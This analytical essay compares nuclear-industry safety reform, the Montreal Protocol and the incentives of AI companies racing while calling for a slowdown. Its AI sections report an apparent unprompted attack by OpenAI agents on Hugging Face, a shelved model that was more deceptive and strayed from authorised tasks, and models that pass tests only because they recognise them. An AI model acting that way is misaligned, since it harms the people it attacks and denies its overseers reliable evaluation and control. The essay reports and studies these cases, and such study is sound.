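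### Davis-Besse again, and Fukushima

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the source of the unheeded 1977 warning, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the water in. Managers had put off inspecting and cleaning the lid for years. The NRC had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February.

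INPO called this a defining moment and blamed a poor safety culture at the plant. It had every American plant study the case, and in 2003 it began special inspections for this kind of corrosion, although the industry had known of such leaks since the early 1980s. Two decades of peer review had not stopped a plant from coming close to a serious accident, but the industry learned from the incident very quickly.

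Japan's experience is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view that crises lead to reform. Its utilities knew about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and took part in the international peer reviews that the industry set up after Chernobyl. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant could exceed 15 metres, but the plant's defences were designed for about 6. The company asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the plant's generators, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had served the industry they were supposed to supervise.

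In Japan, too, an accident at one utility affected all the others. By May 2012, the year after the Fukushima meltdowns, every reactor in the country was idle. But the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen in Japan, which made it awkward to spend money on preventing one. Earlier accidents abroad did not lead Japan's utilities to create a stronger inspection body, modelled on INPO, and they did so only after Fukushima.

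Offshore oil reform also followed a disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to demonstrate that their rigs were safe. The American industry's lobby resisted comparable rules until the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, even though many of the same companies already followed such rules in the North Sea. The oil spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones.

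### When disasters teach

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that puts a known problem on the political agenda. *After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, is the leading work on these events and compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland found that the response depended heavily on who was already organised. Earthquake experts formed a cohesive group that pressed for safer buildings, so earthquakes led to talk of prevention. Hurricanes had no equivalent group and led mostly to relief payments. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, with its pictures of dying animals, ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill law.

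In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland looked for the conditions under which disasters change policy, such as media attention, wide public concern, advocacy groups and ideas that are ready to use. Nuclear power had all of these in 1979. For example, the US Navy already had a demanding system for its nuclear submarines, and INPO's first president was a retired admiral.

But policy can change after a disaster without anyone learning from it. Birkland (2009) argued that official "lessons learned" reports are often "fantasy documents", which exist to show that somebody has done something. A policy brief from the Scholars Strategy Network adds that after a disaster people tend to push for what they already wanted, especially if the response comes before anyone has established the facts. Even real lessons can be too narrow. After *Exxon Valdez*, the oil industry made tankers safer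 but did little about the risks of drilling in deep water.

People learn even less reliably from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

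Some of that could be sensible. Suppose a hazard is fatal either 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the time, and both rates are equally likely. After one escape, the estimated danger next time falls from 30 per cent to about 24. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) showed that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. They found this pattern with hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and oil drilling. The choices were hypothetical, but the industry's reaction to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 looks much the same.

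### The pessimist's answer

A pessimist about AI can accept all of this history. Three Mile Island was close to an ideal accident to learn from, since it terrified the industry and killed nobody. Engineers had misunderstood a valve, but the containment building limited the harm and they could correct their mistake. Yudkowsky argues that failure on the first critical try with AI would leave no chance to do so. Similar reform in AI would therefore depend on earlier accidents that are bad enough to frighten people, mild enough to survive and clear enough to learn from.

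Engineers can use small AI accidents to make stronger systems safer only if those systems have faults similar to those of weaker ones. Developers could test this by using one model's failures to predict how its successor will misbehave, and by checking whether their fixes still work on the successor. If the predictions keep failing, engineers will learn little from small accidents, though the accidents may still prompt politicians to act.

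People also have to interpret the feedback correctly. A melted core is hard to explain away, but a good test result can be misleading if an AI model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The light on the control panel was misleading in a similar way, because it went out whether or not the valve had closed. It would be a good sign if independent investigators with full access to a company's records regularly reached the same account of an incident as the company did. Outside evaluators inside AI companies could carry out these investigations.

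An accident at one AI company would also have to harm the others. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they gained nothing from another utility's accident. An AI company, however, may pick up the customers that a rival loses. The condition therefore holds only if regulators, insurers or the public respond to one company's accident by restricting all of them. The responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether they will.

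The oil spill investigators gave other reasons why INPO might be hard to copy. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, whereas oil companies keep changing their technology, guard their secrets and worry that cooperation will break competition law. AI is closer to oil on these points, though like nuclear power it has only a few leading companies. AI also changes faster than either industry. It took more than eight years to get from INPO's founding to the dismissals at Peach Bottom, and its members were running much the same reactors throughout.

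## The ozone layer: a treaty that changed the incentives

An accident at one American reactor hurt every other reactor owner, so the owners had good reason to police one another. Countries have less reason to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs the ultraviolet light linked to skin cancer. A country that stops damaging it pays the full cost of doing so but shares the benefit with the whole world. This is Olson's free-rider problem on a global scale, and no world government can order a country to contribute. Yet countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals responsible, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties.

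### From a warning to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards until ultraviolet light split them and released chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Producers replied that this was an untested theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful, which required little of the company while the evidence was indirect.

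Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because other propellants and simple pumps worked nearly as well. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned almost all of them. Most of Europe did not follow. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had nearly returned to its 1974 peak.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to cooperate on future measures but did not require any cuts. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* calls the convention a stepping stone. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s, a loss that no model had predicted.

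The ozone hole was an unusual focusing event. Nobody could see it, and scientists had not yet established its cause when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999. In 1990 members decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

### How a trade ban makes joining worthwhile

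Members of the Protocol agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties as games between countries, considers this ban central to the treaty's success. An invented example in the spirit of his analysis shows why.

Suppose ten identical countries use CFCs. A country that gives them up loses 4 points, but every country, itself included, gains 2. If all ten give them up, each ends up 16 points better off. But whatever the others do, a country is 2 points worse off if it gives them up than if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that members of a treaty banning CFCs refuse to trade with non-members, and that both sides lose 1 point for each broken trading relationship.

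| Other countries that have joined | Stay out, no ban | Join, no ban | Stay out, with ban | Join, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 16 |

With the ban, a country is better off staying out if five or fewer of the others have joined, and joining if six or more have. The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which either nobody joins or everybody does. The remaining difficulty is getting the first seven countries to join at the same time. The Protocol's negotiators dealt with this by having the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound alone.

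The real treaty grew in much the same way. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that 46 countries ratified at first, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan, all major producers. As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until they had little choice but to join too, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. By 2009 every country had ratified.

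Countries also have to believe that members will keep a ban like this. With seven countries in and three out, each member loses 3 points from the ban, so members would do better in the short term by dropping it. But each of them could then gain 2 points by leaving, and the treaty would collapse. The Protocol's members found their ban easier to keep than this example suggests, because it covered only a small share of trade and protected their manufacturers from foreign competitors who still used CFCs.

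It is hard to know how much the ban achieved. Members rarely had to use it, which could mean that the threat was very effective or that it was unnecessary. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, is the usual example of a country the ban persuaded.

### Payments, panels and substitutes

Threats were not enough to persuade poorer countries to join, since they had done little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration. In the example, suppose nine countries have joined but the tenth is poor, and giving up CFCs would cost it 13 points. It would get 7 points by joining and 9 by staying out. If it joined, each of the other nine would gain 3 points, 2 from the healthier ozone layer and 1 from restored trade. Together they would gain 27 points, so they could easily pay the poor country slightly more than 2 points to join.

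In 1990, the Protocol's members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of switching to substitutes. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had about ten more years than rich ones to phase out CFCs.

Members still bargain hard over the money. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during November's negotiations. Members settled on $695 million, little more than half the panel's lowest estimate, and nearly half of that sum was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the amount adequate.

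Regular reviews allowed members to begin with modest cuts. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on available substitutes. Members can then speed up the phase-out of any chemical already covered, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives the technical panels much of the credit. Engineers from industries that used CFCs served on these panels and repeatedly found that users could switch sooner than most people had thought.

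The producers also came to see an advantage in regulation. CFCs were an old product with thin profits, whereas a company could patent a substitute and charge more for it. But nobody would build a factory for substitutes while competitors were free to sell cheaper CFCs. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. It endorsed international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it said it would phase out CFCs. Profit was probably not its only motive, since the evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer had become much stronger, and DuPont had reason to fear American rules that would bind it but not its European rivals.

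### Recovery and illegal production

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the 2022 scientific assessment. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

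The size of the hole still depends heavily on the weather. This year's was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica enclosed a bigger area of very cold air. NOAA (2026) reported that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the chemicals as in 2000.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. The most likely explanation was that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was apparently breaking the rules. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted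 using the gas.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records and traced about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has fully explained where the rest came from. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase.

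The damage was probably small because scientists noticed early. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that recovery would be delayed by about two years even if most of the new gas was still trapped in foam and illegal production took another ten years to end. But the detection was partly luck, because the stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Other regions have few stations. At November's meeting, members could not agree on how to run new ones or on further measures against illegal trade.

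A legal exemption may do more harm. Chemical companies can still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. The researchers estimate that at current rates this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, to about 2073 (Down To Earth, *Repair delayed*, 2026). The assessment's date was 2040, and a seven-year delay cannot explain that gap, so the study probably measures recovery by the amount of harmful chemicals in the air.

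### Why climate treaties have done worse

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average. The treaty had no trade ban. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, with 30 per cent added, but it could avoid this by leaving or by negotiating an easier target. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

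Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubted that countries would find a powerful trade ban credible or legitimate, even though adding a ban is the obvious remedy. Suppose that the cost of joining in the ten-country example rises from 4 points to 15. The countries would still be better off if all of them joined, since each would get 5 points. But once nine have joined, the tenth gets 5 by joining and 9 by staying out. The members would have to make the ban nearly 50% harsher to persuade it to join, which would also hurt them more for as long as anyone stayed out. Making almost any product takes energy, and most energy still comes from fossil fuels, so a serious ban could disrupt a large part of world trade.

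The United States also had far more to gain from protecting the ozone layer. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the estimated benefits to the United States were about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer implied that the United States would pay about $325 billion for a benefit of only $12 billion. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions, and many economists now expect much greater damage from climate change. But if the ozone estimates were even roughly right, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, did not face a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade ban and the payments were needed only to bring in other countries.

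A fairer test of the treaty's design is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases, which manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment also includes a trade ban that depends on enough countries joining. In the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and his co-authors argue that this makes it in every country's interest to ratify. They may be right, but the ban does not start until 2033, so cheap substitutes and money from the fund may explain much of the progress so far.

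CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Barrett pointed out in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that the Montreal Protocol had already done more to limit greenhouse gases than Kyoto. He recommended dividing the climate problem into separate agreements on individual gases and industries, each with its own enforcement. Governments chose a broader approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The American withdrawal from Paris took effect on 27 January 2026 (Zaelke, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*), and this November's climate talks in Turkey failed to agree on a proposed pact (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

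### The treaty as a model for AI

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, cites the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can agree to restrict a profitable technology. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for a framework convention on AI that combines a wide scope with specific duties. The ozone treaties developed similarly, with the broad Vienna Convention followed by detailed obligations in the Montreal Protocol. But the Kyoto Protocol also grew out of a framework convention, so this form doesn't guarantee that a treaty will work.

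The best argument for the comparison is that a handful of firms made most of the world's CFCs, just as a handful now make the advanced chips that the most capable AI models need. Governments that controlled the supply of chips could block their sale to countries outside a treaty.

Barrett's analysis also gives a reason for doubt, although he developed it for environmental treaties. The ban on CFC trade put pressure on countries outside the treaty because each faced many members. In AI, the two countries that matter most are the United States and China. If one stays out, the other cannot isolate it without significant economic losses, and a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. A trade ban could help bring smaller countries into an agreement between those two, but it could not replace that agreement.

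AI also has no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but nobody yet sells a version of the most capable AI that is reliably safe and keeps its commercial value. A company that had one would have the same reason as DuPont to ask for strict rules.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air in other countries, but training an AI model leaves no trace in the air. Inspectors could look for large data centres and their electricity use, though they would still need to find out what the computers were doing. Some supporters of the ozone model want governments to set measurable limits on what AI systems can do, but they are improving so fast that such limits could soon be out of date.

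Time may matter most. The cuts countries agreed to in 1987 were too small to save the ozone layer, but members had years to strengthen them. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a weak first treaty with regular reviews might be enough. But if Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try, members might have no chance to correct a treaty that was too weak.

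## AI companies that call for a slowdown while competing

The argument about AI assumes that insiders see the danger but that their incentives keep them from acting on it. The leading companies have left an unusually full record on both points. In 2023 they kept training models despite a public call to pause. By September 2026 several of their chief executives were themselves calling for a slowdown, yet within two months two of those executives' companies had released the most capable models on the market. People trapped by competition would behave this way, but so might people who doubt the danger or benefit from talking about it.

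### From the pause letter to the pacing essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but no major developer stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

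The refusal to pause in 2023 may not have been a failure of coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense to him then because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This account, given three years later, serves his interests as a competitor, but if he believed it in 2023, competition did not force him to reject a pause. An inadequate equilibrium requires a known, better alternative, and in 2023 the people in charge did not agree that a pause was one.

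By July 2026, many more people at the leading AI companies thought they might need to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. But the signatories asked only for the option of slowing down, so people who disagreed about when to use it could all sign.

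OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

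An employee can resign without anyone else's cooperation, but the company can hire a replacement, so a resignation matters mainly for the attention it attracts. Coxon's attracted a good deal, and four days later Amodei published his essay. He was alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, because the other steps required the cooperation of other companies and governments.

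Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that Google's leaders agreed within a day. These responses are much better evidence that insiders see the danger than Yudkowsky's impression of a few leaders in 2021. But it is easy to endorse a slowdown without specifying how much to slow down. Amodei wanted progress that would "still seem fast", and Musk did not say what he wanted.

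### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a list of precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

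Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

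When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason that would have applied even without competitors. It said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

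Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It had met its existing requirements by itself, at what it called reasonable cost. It gave up the promise because it expected competition to make the promise too expensive. Pessimism about coordination can become self-fulfilling in this way. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies had now said publicly that their caution depended on what their competitors did. In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company does not expect to keep protects nobody, and Anthropic withdrew this one openly. It also committed to stricter safeguards if it can be confident that its competitors are adopting them too.

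### What the companies did after the essay

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks from mid-August examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks with clear answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

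The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The finding also does not show that Anthropic sped up after asking everyone to slow down, because much of the acceleration came before Amodei's essay, and he gave the acceleration as one of his reasons for writing it.

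Anthropic is close to a threshold in its own policy, which calls for much stronger safeguards if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Under a policy like Anthropic's from 2023, a company that reached such a threshold unprepared would have had to pause. The current policy requires Anthropic to report on the risks and submit the report to outside reviewers, but it only recommends the strictest safeguards.

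In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI had also paused parts of its development after the attack on Hugging Face. These were real restraints that no rival had to match. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems, since customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the company had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November.

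Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored a record 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, five points more than GPT-6 Astra had scored two months before. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was roughly twice the usual gain for two months, though one release is a poor measure of a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2. Ten days after the release, Anthropic sold shares to the public for about $81 billion. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the Associated Press (2026) called the offering the largest on record.

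On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect the finished model from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would wait longer if necessary. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next one.

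Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the delay may have very little effect on danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran it through a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thought the model somewhat underestimated the effect. The 14-day wait had a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown, but his estimate does not contradict Amodei's claim, because a six-week delay can be long enough for a company to lose its lead and still give society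 very little extra time.

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay had set Anthropic back even that much. The company might have just finished a round of pretraining and had other uses for its computers until January. Outsiders cannot check this, but evaluators inside the company could.

### A model of the race

A company's willingness to be careful may depend on how far ahead it is and what it knows about its rivals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's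 system works as intended equals the safety level that team chose. If the system doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 point for winning safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The quantity *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum *m*. With *n* teams, the equilibrium levels of safety, which can never exceed 1, are:

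- *m*/(*ne*) for every team, if nobody knows any team's ability, including their own;
- *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) for a team of ability *c*, if each team knows only its own;
- the leader's margin over the runner-up, divided by *e*, for the leading team, if everyone knows everything.

These formulas give the following average chances of disaster when *m* is 2.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own ability | Everyone knows everything |
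|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

If neither of the two hostile teams knows who is ahead, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent, but only 90 per cent of its wins would be safe, so its expected score would drop from 0.50 to 0.49. If both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3, the team behind cannot win by being careful and has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions. To stay in front, the leader must lower its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

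Learning more can sometimes reduce the danger, though in every case the teams are safest when they know nothing. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and abilities between 0 and 1, the danger is zero when they know nothing, 56 per cent when each knows only its own ability, and 42 per cent when each knows both. More enmity also increases the danger, unless the teams are already taking every precaution. More teams usually increase it too, but if enmity is low and each team knows only its own ability, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger, because the top team in a larger group tends to have more ability and can take more precautions.

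AI companies are much nearer to the right-hand column than the left. They publish benchmark scores, sell their models to one another's engineers and, if Amodei is right, are separated by a few months at most. A lead that narrow leaves the front-runner little room for caution. A company can also have enmity without ill will. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposed that Anthropic sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it moves quickly and 60 per cent if someone else does. A company with those beliefs values a rival's victory at three quarters of its own, which resembles an enmity of 0.25.

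The model's assumptions limit how well it applies to real companies. Its race happens once and has one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. The teams in the model agree on how much danger each cut in safety creates, but real developers do not. The teams also choose without talking, watching one another or fearing a regulator. The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, although some safety work also improves the product. Most important, the information that does harm in the model is about the teams' ability. Information about their precautions could reduce the danger, because it lets rivals check that a promise is being kept. Evaluators inside a company learn about both ability and precautions, so it matters which they publish.

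### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, publishes its methods and attracts employees who care about it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks this process strongly counteracts it.

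There is some evidence that one company's safety commitments lead others to make similar ones. Within months of Anthropic's policy of September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later introduced filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came within hours of Amodei's. But in its February review, Anthropic reported less success with the rest of the plan. Reaching the policy's thresholds had not produced much agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly.

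The practices that spread cost little compared with what a company can gain in reputation, recruits or protection from lawsuits. Many of the nuclear industry's reforms likewise paid for themselves. A company that slows down, however, gives up revenue that its rivals can take. If companies imitate one another, they can also imitate retreats, such as making their safety requirements depend on what competitors do.

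Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, the blogger who drew pessimistic lessons from the pandemic, argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to join that race as well as to match its example. This would be worthwhile only if the best current practice were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and he thinks it falls far short. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

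The disagreement is partly about how hard the technical problem is. If careful engineering can make the risks "very small", as Amodei believes, spreading good practice is worth some extra speed. But if alignment needs years of research that nobody has done yet, the extra speed leaves less time to do it. Even if Amodei is right, judging whether the strategy has helped requires knowing how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals, which nobody has measured.

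### Which game the companies are in

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says the companies seem to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description is closer to a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma each company would do better to keep racing even if it were sure the other would slow down. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used a term that covers both games, "collective action problem", in an interview with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

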